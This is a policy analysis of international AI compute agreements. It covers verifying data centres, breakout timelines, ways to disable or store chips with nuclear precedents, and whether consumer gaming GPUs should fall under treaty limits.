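A monitored site is useful only if inspectors can tell permitted work from forbidden training. They can confirm today that a chip is present and how much power it draws. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inspectors could start checking chip locations immediately if governments let them into the data centers. It is much harder to tell what a running chip is computing. Still, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect that states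 could verify rules about what happens inside data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort.

In the first few years, inspectors would rely on cruder signs, such as the traffic between chips, which is usually heavier when training a model than when answering users' questions. But newer training methods can look a lot like serving customers, so an owner could hide forbidden training inside a busy commercial service. Inspectors who could not rule this out would have to order the chips switched off, and the owner would lose the benefit that made consolidation attractive.

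### How fast a country could break out

The stronger argument for destruction applies even if monitoring works perfectly. A government could still expel the inspectors, and the question is then how long other countries would have to respond.

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If a site has 100,000 of them and achieves 40% of that speed, then

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

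At that rate, performing 10²⁶ FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. These assumptions are cautious; with 8-bit arithmetic at half the rated speed, as in the earlier examples, the same site would need 12 days.

The next table uses the slower rate. Its last column gives the size of the training run for xAI's Grok 4, the largest run with a public estimate in 2025. Epoch AI estimated it at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and developers have probably done larger runs since.

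| H100s available | 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's ceiling) | 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 months | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 5 months |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 15 days |

Real runs would take longer, especially in the bottom row, because it is hard to keep a million chips working together. The country would also need time for preparation and failed attempts, although it could do much of the preparation before expelling anyone. But it could train its existing models further instead of starting from scratch. A site with 100,000 H100s would pass MIRI's limit of 10²³ FLOP for such training in about 42 minutes.

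The warning time would also shrink if research into better algorithms continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that pace, 100,000 chips could do a month's worth of their earlier work in about a day. This is one reason their draft restricts such research as well as chip use.

### How long it would take to rebuild

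Destroying the chips would help much less if the factories stayed open. At the production rates the Hudson Institute cites for 2026, the United States could replace 100,000 H100-equivalents in about two days, and Huawei could do it in three to eight months. The buildings, power lines and cooling systems would still be there for the new chips.

Closing the factories but leaving them intact might add another year or so, because an advanced chip spends months in production and the operators would need to recall staff and restart suppliers. Scher and colleagues expect that rebuilding could take "a decade or more" if governments had also decommissioned the supply chain, and Krueger's estimate is similar. Both estimates are judgments by people who work on AI, and there is no precedent to test them against.

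Scher and colleagues accept a month of warning, even though a decade would be better, because they want to preserve the safe use of existing models. They are also optimistic that good monitoring, backed by governments determined to enforce the rules, could stop a violator in time. They acknowledge that the shorter warning is a problem, and say that their draft may not strike the best balance between safety and political feasibility.

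That confidence depends on what the other governments would do in those 29 days. They would know about the violation on the first day, but they would then have to agree that it was serious, give the violator a chance to back down, and possibly attack its data centers. This is believable against a small country, but against the United States or China it would mean threatening a nuclear power over an AI system that did not yet exist.

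Destruction also has an advantage if the agreement falls apart without anyone having planned a breakout. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter preferred heavy limits on the supply of computing power, thinking they could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Elsewhere, a reader suggested that the deal should require destroying much of the existing stock of chips, so that a collapse would not return everyone to where they started. One of the plan's authors replied in the first discussion that Plan S, the scenario's option for a much longer halt, "might even be better than Plan A".

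The risk of leaving chips intact depends on how long the agreement has to last. If it had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, the chance of collapse would be 23% within five years and 64% within twenty. Plan A accepts that such deals rarely last, and aims to finish its work in a decade or two. MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades, so it has more reason to worry about what would be left when the agreement ended. But after twenty years most of today's chips would be worn out or obsolete, so chip factories would matter far more than the existing stock.

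### Centrifuges under seal, a reactor core in concrete

Iran's nuclear program is the best test of these arguments because Iran stored some of its equipment and disabled the rest. In 2015 it had about 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Under a deal with the United States and five other powers, it kept about 6,000 installed and put more than 13,000 into storage, where the IAEA monitored them with seals and cameras. It also shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia. American officials said the deal lengthened Iran's breakout time, here the time needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year.

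The United States left the deal in May 2018. Iran began exceeding its limits in July 2019, and over the next few years it took centrifuges out of storage and reinstalled them. By early 2023 a senior Pentagon official put the breakout time at about 12 days.

The seals let inspectors know when the stored machines came out, but this did not stop Iran. Saboteurs temporarily damaged one enrichment plant, but the first large air strikes on the plants did not come until June 2025. The United Nations sanctions that the deal had lifted returned that September, more than six years after the first breach. If governments responded anywhere near this slowly to a chip breakout, the violator would finish training long before they acted.

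The outcome was different at Arak, where Iran was building a reactor that could have produced plutonium for weapons. In January 2016 Iran removed the reactor's core vessel and filled it with concrete, which the IAEA confirmed. That core never went back into use. But in 2019 the head of Iran's atomic agency, Ali Akbar Salehi, revealed that Iran had secretly bought a second set of tubes for it. The reactor was still unfinished when Israel bombed it in June 2025, so the spare tubes made no difference, though they might have if Iran had been in a hurry. As with the SS-23 missiles, permanently destroying the declared item did not show whether there were undeclared ones.

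Libya gave up its equipment altogether. After Muammar Gaddafi agreed in December 2003 to abandon the country's weapons programs, American aircraft removed about 25 tonnes of equipment and documents in January 2004, and a ship took several hundred tonnes more in March. The centrifuge parts went to Oak Ridge, as Kazakhstan's uranium had. Libya had no equipment left to reassemble when Gaddafi faced a rebellion and NATO air strikes in 2011.

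Libya was an easy case, though. It had barely got its centrifuges working, and it had bought the parts from a smuggling network that other governments were breaking up. Iran could make its own centrifuges, and after 2019 it installed many that were better than those it had stored, so destroying the stored machines would have slowed Iran but not stopped it. China has chip factories, so it is more like Iran, while a country without them is more like Libya.

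Libya's experience may also have made other governments less willing to disarm. North Korea has cited Gaddafi's overthrow as a reason to keep its nuclear weapons. Giving up chips would not leave a government as vulnerable to invasion as giving up nuclear weapons, but the government might fear that its rivals would take advantage once it had no chips left to restart.

### Measures between use and destruction

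Several measures would add to the warning time without destroying the chips. The delays below are rough estimates for a site with 100,000 H100s, based on how long the physical work would take. Nobody has tried any of these measures as part of an agreement.

| Measure | Delay before training could start | What inspectors can confirm today |
|---|---|---|
| Switching chips off under seal | Hours to a few days | That the site draws almost no power and the seals are intact |
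| Removing transformers and cooling equipment | Weeks with spares, otherwise up to a year or more | That the equipment is gone, but not that there are no spares |
| Removing switches and cables | Weeks to about four months | That the ports are empty, but not that there are no spares |
| Storing chips in a third country | A few months, if the host returns them | That the chips are in storage |
| Disabling chips remotely | None if the owner has bypassed the switch | Very little on existing chips |

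Inspectors can easily check that a large site has switched off most of its chips, because 100,000 running H100s draw about 150 megawatts, based on the power use per chip at the Colossus data center. A meter can measure that power, and satellites can detect the heat. Confirming that every chip is off is harder. A thousand running chips would add only 1.5 megawatts, which could be mistaken for the power used by lighting, pumps and offices, yet they could reach MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in a month. Inspectors would need meters or seals on every row of racks.

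An owner can quickly turn the power back on, so the main benefit of sealing a power switch, as with Iran's centrifuges, is that everyone learns immediately when the owner breaks the seal. Removing the large transformers would cause a longer delay, because new ones often take over a year to arrive. Even this might not delay a determined government for long, since xAI used gas turbines to power Colossus before the local grid could supply enough electricity.

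In practice, only the networking equipment between servers is worth removing. Removing the memory from an H100 would probably ruin the chip. Ordinary server memory can be removed, but it is easy to replace.

xAI said it built the first part of Colossus, with 100,000 chips, in 122 days, so rewiring an existing site should take less than four months. A violator that had hidden spare switches might need only a few weeks, and it would be hard to stop anyone from acquiring them, because ordinary data centers use similar equipment.

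The country might also train over slow connections. Astral Codex Ten reports that the largest decentralized training run so far reached about 0.1% of frontier scale. If Grok 4 is taken as the frontier, that is about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half of MIRI's ceiling. Removing the links could therefore considerably delay a frontier-sized run, but it would do little to enforce a limit as low as MIRI's.

**Storage in a third country.** Iran could not simply take back the uranium it had sent to Russia, and had to enrich more. Chips stored abroad would likewise be out of reach if the host refused to send them back. Transport itself would add little delay, since 100,000 H100s in their servers weigh about 1,600 tonnes and would fit on some 16 large cargo flights.

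The chips could stay in use there, with their owners logging in remotely, which would suit a small country with no plans to train frontier models. It is hard to think of a host that both the United States and China would trust and that neither could pressure. The host could also seize the chips and start its own AI project.

**Remote disablement.** A working remote off switch would be better than any of these delays because it could stop a breakout already under way. But a government planning a breakout would try to disable the switch first, while it still appeared to be following the rules. The safest design is probably a chip that stops unless it regularly receives a new signed permission, so that cutting the connection shuts it down. Chips already in use do not have this feature. Scher and colleagues, relying on a 2024 study by Onni Aarne and colleagues, expect that controls strong enough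 to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop. They think owners could retrofit existing chips in one to two years if authorities were already tracking the chips.

According to Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, American policymakers increasingly favor location verification, but as a way to catch smugglers. Knowing a chip's location would help inspectors find it but would not let them turn it off. Scher and colleagues also warn that an owner could decline to install new firmware, so they want inspectors to have physical access first.

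Political objections may be harder to overcome than technical ones. Each government could shut down the other's data centers and expect the same in return, which Plan A calls "mutually assured compute destruction". *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that countries would be very reluctant to sign a deal whose failure could wipe out a growing part of their economies, especially when the plan has no clear procedure for settling disputes before one side orders a shutdown.

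A graduated switch would partly address this objection. A government that suspected a violation could first halt only the suspected site. If the accused government didn't let inspectors in within a fixed period, the halt would extend to its other sites. The period could be a few days at most, because a site with 100,000 H100s that the switch could not halt could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP within a month.

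## Whether consumer gaming GPUs must be included

Most AI accelerators are in data centers, but millions of home computers contain consumer GPUs, which are graphics cards sold to the public mainly for games. These cards can do much of the same work. An agreement that ignored them might let a violator train a forbidden model without using any monitored chips, but covering all of them would require governments to regulate a common household product.

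### How gaming cards compare with AI accelerators

How a gaming GPU compares with an AI accelerator depends heavily on the number format. The H100 and the RTX 5080, a high-end gaming card, both perform roughly 50 trillion operations per second on the 32-bit numbers that games use. But AI training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and the H100 has far more circuitry for those. In an online discussion of an earlier MIRI treaty draft, one commenter put the two chips at about the same speed but later acknowledged this difference.

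The table lists Nvidia's ratings for its two fastest gaming cards, from 2022 and 2025, and for two data-center chips. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s). The B200 figures are for the version in Nvidia's rack-sized systems.

| | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit speed | 83 | 105 | 67 | 80 |
| 16-bit speed | 165 | 210 | 989 | 2,500 |
| 8-bit speed | 330 | 419 | 1,979 | 5,000 |
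| Memory (GB) | 24 | 32 | 80 | 192 |
| Link to other chips (GB per second) | 64 | 128 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Power (watts) | 450 | 575 | 700 | 1,200 |
| Price | $1,600 at launch | $2,000 at launch | About $25,000 | $33,000–42,000 |

About five RTX 5090s match the speed of one H100 at both 16-bit and 8-bit precision. Baker and colleagues rate gaming cards higher, equating 100 high-end ones with 33 H100s. The difference probably comes from the precision at which the cards add up their results. Training normally keeps running totals at 32-bit precision, and Nvidia limits its gaming cards to half speed when they do this. With less precise totals, an RTX 4090 reaches 661 TFLOP/s at 8 bits, a third of the H100's speed.

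Gaming cards are also cheap for their speed. At the launch price, five RTX 5090s cost $10,000, well under half the price of an H100, although shops have often charged more. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report on building verification into AI chips, notes that large companies still don't use gaming cards for AI, for legal and practical reasons. Nvidia's software license forbids most data-center use. Five RTX 5090s also draw four times as much power as the H100 they replace, and they exchange data through ordinary expansion slots, at about a seventh of the H100's speed.

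### How many cards would reach MIRI's limit

MIRI's draft originally defined its limit of 16 H100s by speed alone, at about 15,800 TFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026), a MIRI study, recommends adding a memory limit of 1,280 GB, the total in 16 H100s. If every type of memory counted, gaming cards would always reach the memory limit before the speed limit.

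| Card | Cards to reach the speed limit | Cards to reach the memory limit |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 76 | 40 |
| RTX 4090 | 96 | 54 |
| RTX 4090 modified to hold 48 GB | 96 | 27 |
| RTX 5080 | 141 | 80 |

By Baker and colleagues' ratio, 48 high-end cards would reach the speed limit.

Rahman's version, however, would count only the high-bandwidth memory used in data-center chips. Gaming cards use a cheaper kind, so a company with a large room of them for rendering films would not exceed the memory limit. The limit on computing speed would still restrict each site to 76 RTX 5090s. Counting all memory would lower that number to 40.

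### How many of these cards exist

Nobody publishes a count of top gaming cards, but data from Steam, the largest online store for PC games, allow a rough estimate. Steam had about 130 million monthly users when its owner, Valve, last gave a figure. In Valve's surveys from late 2025, a little over 1% of users had an RTX 4090 or 5090, which suggests about 1.6 million cards. With sales since then and cards in workstations and Chinese servers included, a reasonable round total is 3 million, but it could easily be wrong by a million either way.

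Three million cards would have about as much computing power as 600,000 H100s, or a million by Baker and colleagues' ratio. That is 3–5% of the computing power of the AI accelerators sold by the end of 2025, and about the same as Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China.

Cheaper gaming cards are much more numerous. Manufacturers ship around 35 million desktop graphics cards a year, and a typical mid-range model has about 3% of an H100's speed. Five years of sales would therefore amount to about 5 million H100-equivalents. But a violator would need more than 30 of these cards to replace each H100, and many have only 8 GB of memory.

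### Do top gaming cards count as AI chips?

MIRI's draft counts GPUs as AI chips but doesn't make clear whether gaming cards are included. One person who worked on the earlier draft expected it to cover the powerful desktop GPUs that Nvidia markets for AI, which are often within a factor of three of data-center chips. They thought banning the best gaming cards would be "not so bad", but banning laptops would be very costly or impossible. They held these views weakly and wanted to leave the definition to the agreement's technical body.

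Other MIRI work covers less hardware. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites MIRI's draft as an example of proposals that generally exclude consumer hardware.

A numerical definition could settle the question, but it would probably include the best gaming cards. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* counts a chip as relevant to AI if its total processing performance is at least 4,000 and its performance per square millimeter of silicon is also high enough. Total processing performance is the chip's speed in TFLOP/s multiplied by the number of bits in the format. The RTX 5090 scores about 6,700 and the RTX 4090 about 5,300, so both qualify, while the RTX 5080 falls slightly short at 3,600. American export rules use the same measure with a cut-off of 4,800. They have restricted sales of the RTX 4090 to China since 2023, so at least one government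 already treats a gaming card as a strategic good.

### The argument for including them

The argument for including gaming GPUs is that they can do the computing that AI requires, that people can pool them, and that a given capability needs less computing every year.

Consumer gaming GPUs could clearly be used to reach the training limits in MIRI's draft. If an RTX 5090 has a fifth of an H100's speed and achieves half its rating, about 300 of them could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's main limit, in six months. They would cost $600,000 at the launch price and draw about as much power as a supermarket. Reaching the lower limit of 10²³ FLOP, which applies to further training of existing models, would take 40 cards about five months. That is few enough cards to stay within either limit on hardware at one site.

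These times assume that the cards would work together as efficiently as H100s in a data center. They would be less efficient, so the second premise is about how much speed a violator would lose by connecting ordinary cards, in one building or over the internet.

Chips normally need very fast links during training because they share results after every small step. In a newer family of methods, called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before sharing results, which are compressed before they are sent. Rahman simulated such runs with at most 16 H100-equivalents per site, an ordinary 100-megabit internet connection, and a two-year limit. The simulated developer exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP with less than $2 million of hardware and 10²⁵ FLOP with about $31 million. Distributing the chips roughly tripled the cost at 10²⁵ FLOP. Efficiency fell so quickly at larger scales that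 10²⁶ FLOP required $3.8 billion.

Those results undermine the idea that training needs one conspicuous building, at least near MIRI's limit, but they are less informative about gaming cards because Rahman modeled only data-center chips. The cheapest setups relied on those chips' large memories, since each site normally has to hold a full copy of the model. Forty RTX 5090s have as much memory as 16 H100s but half the speed, so a violator limited to 1,280 GB per site would need about twice as many sites. Slow links between the cards at each site would cause further losses that Rahman's figures don't include.

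The simulation also goes far beyond anything developers have tried. Rahman fitted the simulation's main efficiency estimates to experiments on models with at most 16 billion weights, trained at no more than 16 sites. The simulation's predictions held up against Covenant-72B, the largest published run of this kind, which trained a model with 72.7 billion weights using 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. But Astral Codex Ten points out that even the largest decentralized run so far used dedicated AI chips in different places.

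There is some direct evidence that developers can train a model on a mix of gaming and workstation cards. backlist's *Pluralis is training an open model on consumer GPUs*, a brief item on a news aggregator, reports a coordinated run on RTX 4090s, RTX 5090s and workstation cards. It doesn't give the size of the run, so it doesn't show how far the method can scale.

A violator could also put the cards in one building, and Chinese workshops have already adapted them for this. After the United States restricted the RTX 4090 in late 2023, press reports described factories moving the processors and memory from gaming cards to slimmer boards that suit servers. By 2025 traders were selling RTX 4090s with 48 GB of memory, twice the original amount, and workshops were converting RTX 5090s too. Some of the stripped cards that second-hand buyers have received may come from this trade. Buyers seem to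 use the converted cards mostly to run or slightly adjust existing models, and there is no public evidence of a frontier training run on them. But the conversions show that people will gather gaming cards in data centers when better chips are hard to get, and that inspectors can't assume a card still has its original memory.

### How fast the computing requirement falls

Scher and colleagues argue that if the computation needed for a given capability kept falling by a factor of three each year, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and monitoring data centers would no longer be enough. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models, brought a 7.2-fold saving, or about two years of normal progress, according to the study that produced the threefold figure.

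Training costs fall even faster because chips also get cheaper. CNAS projects that the cost of training a model of given ability will fall about 1,000-fold in five years, which is close to what the other estimates imply. If algorithms improve threefold a year and each dollar buys 1.37 times as much computing each year, the figure Rahman uses, costs would fall about 4.1-fold a year, or nearly 1,200-fold over five years.

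An agreement could slow algorithmic progress considerably. After corresponding with the people who wrote MIRI's draft, Rahman assumed that algorithms would still improve by a factor of 1.5 a year under a treaty, because no ban on research works perfectly.

| Fall in the computation needed | At 3× a year | At 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |
| A hundredfold | 4.2 years | 11.4 years |

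However, slower progress has the drawback of making longer training runs worthwhile. Today a developer who spends two years on one training run will probably lose to a rival who starts later with better chips and methods. Rahman estimates that the longest sensible run is about four and a half months under current conditions and would be two years under a treaty. A violator who trained for two years would need less than a fifth as many cards as one who had to finish in four and a half months.

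The threefold figure may also overstate the danger from small clusters. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that most past efficiency gains came from changes that help large models far more than small ones. If so, a group with a few hundred gaming cards would benefit less from new research than a company with a data center. Still, governments couldn't rely on future gains following the same pattern.

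### The case for leaving them out

Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement could probably exempt consumer GPUs. They expect inspectors and intelligence agencies to notice quickly if a government or large company used them on a large scale. They also doubt that enough cards exist for anyone to stockpile a dangerous number, and expect that anyone trying to buy a large share of the supply would attract attention. They think officials could not realistically recall the cards already sold, so restricting new ones would hardly hamper malicious users and would not be worthwhile.

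Their point about numbers depends on how large a training run must be to be dangerous. One percent of 3 million top cards is 30,000, or about 6,000 H100-equivalents. Like a small share of the smuggled chips, that is too few for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP but more than enough for one of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Cryptocurrency mining is a useful test of whether people would notice a stockpile. By one industry estimate, miners and speculators bought about 700,000 mid-range and high-end graphics cards in the first three months of 2021. Shops ran out and prices soared, which people widely noticed, and this supports Aarne and Petrie. But miners also filled warehouses with cards, and retailers' limits on purchases per customer did little to stop them. A project that needed only 300 cards would not have noticeably affected prices.

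Aarne and Petrie give another reason for tolerating small amounts of uncontrolled computing. Better algorithms also benefit the developers with the most chips, so those developers should stay ahead and be able to build defenses against whatever smaller groups produce. This argument is plausible under Plan A, which would let monitored developers keep advancing, but it fails under MIRI's draft, which would hold legal AI roughly at its current level while a hidden group could keep improving. The two plans could reasonably treat gaming cards differently for this reason.

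Plan A's reassurance about consumer hardware rests on an estimate, reported by Astral Codex Ten, that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together. The Chinese government might conceivably assemble that many, but not secretly. Under the plan, the question would be reconsidered if consumer hardware production seemed likely to roughly double, which would happen in the mid-2030s at current growth rates.

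The estimate is for average devices, most of which are phones, whereas a violator would choose the best gaming cards. It is also for training a frontier model. If that means a run the size of Grok 4's, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, then a run at MIRI's limit would need only 0.01–0.02% of the world's devices. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favorable review, objects that the plan's arguments about covert projects depend on plausible but uncertain guesses about how much computing such a project would need, and the same doubt applies here.

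### Five ways to treat gaming cards

Governments have several options between ignoring the cards and collecting them. The costs below use the estimate of 3 million top cards at $2,000–4,000 each.

| Option | Effect on cards already sold | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | None | None | Leaves about 600,000 H100-equivalents uncontrolled |
| Cap on cards per site | Makes large groups of cards illegal unless monitored | Inspections of some businesses | Many small sites can work together |
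| Buyback of the top tier | Removes the cards that owners hand in | $6–12 billion | Millions of small holders |
| Sales tracking | Covers only resales | Paperwork for sellers | Buyers can split their orders |
| Redesigned future cards | None | Engineering, and less useful cards | Takes years, and hackers may undo it |

A full exemption for gaming GPUs is sensible if only very large training runs are dangerous. Under MIRI's limit, it would create a loophole, because an operator could legally use a warehouse of 300 RTX 5090s for computation that would be illegal on 60 H100s.

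A **cap per site** closes that loophole with little disruption. The agreement would only need to classify the top cards as AI chips, and its cluster rules would apply to any site with more than 76 RTX 5090s, or more than 40 if all memory counted. People with one or two cards at home would notice no difference. The agreement should list particular models, because a memory limit that counted every graphics card would catch an internet café with more than 160 computers that each have 8 GB of graphics memory. Some film studios and universities would have to register, and inspectors would need to check the actual memory of any card that someone might have modified.

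A violator could get around the cap by spreading 300 cards over eight sites and connecting them over the internet. Rahman considers limiting internet speeds and monitoring traffic ineffective against this, because the sites need only an ordinary connection and the violator can disguise the traffic. Whistleblowers are more promising, because every extra site needs people to install and maintain the hardware.

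A **buyback of the top tier** would cost $6 billion or more and be a poor use of money. The launch price of $2,000 per card is about $10,000 per H100-equivalent, half the middle price used earlier for AI accelerators. But officials would have to deal with millions of small holders, as in the gun programs, instead of a few large companies. If owners surrendered only 43% of the cards, which is the lower estimate for banned guns in Australia, 1.7 million cards would remain. Most would belong to people who just want to play games, but anyone who wanted cards for forbidden training would keep theirs too. Many sellers would also buy a replacement if shops still sold new cards.

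Sales tracking would cost far less. Aarne and Petrie suggest asking distributors to prove that a random sample of their cards went to ordinary customers. These checks would probably reveal an order for 10,000 cards, but perhaps not 300 cards bought through thirty small companies. Rahman compares the problem to money laundering, where investigators look for people who split large payments to stay below the reporting limit. The same methods could work for gaming cards, especially if online marketplaces reported accounts that repeatedly bought used ones.

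**Redesigning cards** would make new ones less suitable for training. Aarne and Petrie mention video game consoles, which make it hard to run software the manufacturer hasn't approved, and suggest a small tax on chips that can run anything or have fast networking. Plan A might allow unlimited sales of cards that can't train AI and limit the rest with tradable permits. Nvidia has already removed one relevant feature for its own reasons. The RTX 3090 of 2020 had a connector that linked two cards directly, but the RTX 4090 and 5090 don't have one.

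Software limits have a worse record. In 2021 Nvidia sold gaming cards designed to slow down when they detected cryptocurrency mining. Within weeks the company accidentally released software that removed the limit from one model, and by the following year miners had found ways around it on most of the others. An AI limit would have to be built into the silicon and block training without blocking the AI features that modern games use to sharpen images.

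A card might instead detect training and report it. Rahman and Tajdari trained a program to detect it from nine routine readings, such as power use, temperature and memory use, on nine Nvidia GPU models, including the RTX 5090. The program was right 98.2% of the time, but only 43–87% of the time on the hardest disguised workloads. It also wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training workloads. At that rate, there would be about 90,000 false alarms at once if every top card in the world were doing something innocent. Monitoring people's home computers would also be far more intrusive than monitoring data centers.

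A redesign would also conflict with other national goals. Hazy Research's *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025) proposes that the United States use the idle AI processors in people's laptops to run models. A government that took this advice would want consumer devices to become better at AI. That goal is compatible with a redesign only if designers can make a chip that runs models well but trains them badly, which is difficult because both tasks consist largely of the same arithmetic.

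### If the dangerous threshold falls

The next table shows roughly how many RTX 5090s it would take to complete a dangerous training run in six months, depending on how much computing such a run takes today. It assumes the cards achieve half their rated speed. If slow connections tripled the hardware required, as in Rahman's example, every number would be three times as large.

| Dangerous scale today | Cards needed today | After a tenfold fall | After a hundredfold fall |
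|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 300,000 | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 30,000 | 3,000 | 300 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 300 | 30 | 3 |

If the dangerous scale is 10²⁷ FLOP, governments can exempt gaming cards for now. A violator would need a tenth of the world's top gaming cards and about 250 megawatts of power. If better algorithms lowered the dangerous scale tenfold, the cards would still draw about 25 megawatts, enough for satellites to detect them if they were in one building. After a hundredfold fall, 3,000 cards would draw only about 2.5 megawatts, which satellites might miss, so governments would need to set a cap per site and track sales. If algorithms improve by a factor of 1.5 a year, a hundredfold fall is more than a decade away. Most of today's cards would have worn out by then, and redesigned ones could have replaced them.

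At 10²⁶ FLOP, the same problems arise one step earlier. Satellites might miss the cluster after a tenfold fall, and after a hundredfold fall it would fit in a small warehouse. Governments would have reason to introduce the cap immediately and start redesigning cards, because a new design takes years to reach most users.

If the dangerous scale is already 10²⁴ FLOP, as MIRI's draft cautiously assumes, the cap is needed from the first day. If the dangerous scale fell tenfold, the limit for unmonitored sites would have to drop from 16 H100-equivalents to 1.6, or eight RTX 5090s, to give the same protection. That would affect many small design studios and research groups, but officials could probably still enforce it. After a hundredfold fall, the limit would be 0.16 H100-equivalents, less than a single RTX 5090.

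If the agreement's threshold fell below the computing power of a single top gaming card, neither a buyback nor a cap would work, because every owner of such a card would be over the limit. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and consider it morally undesirable to try. Their draft restricts research to keep the threshold from falling that far.
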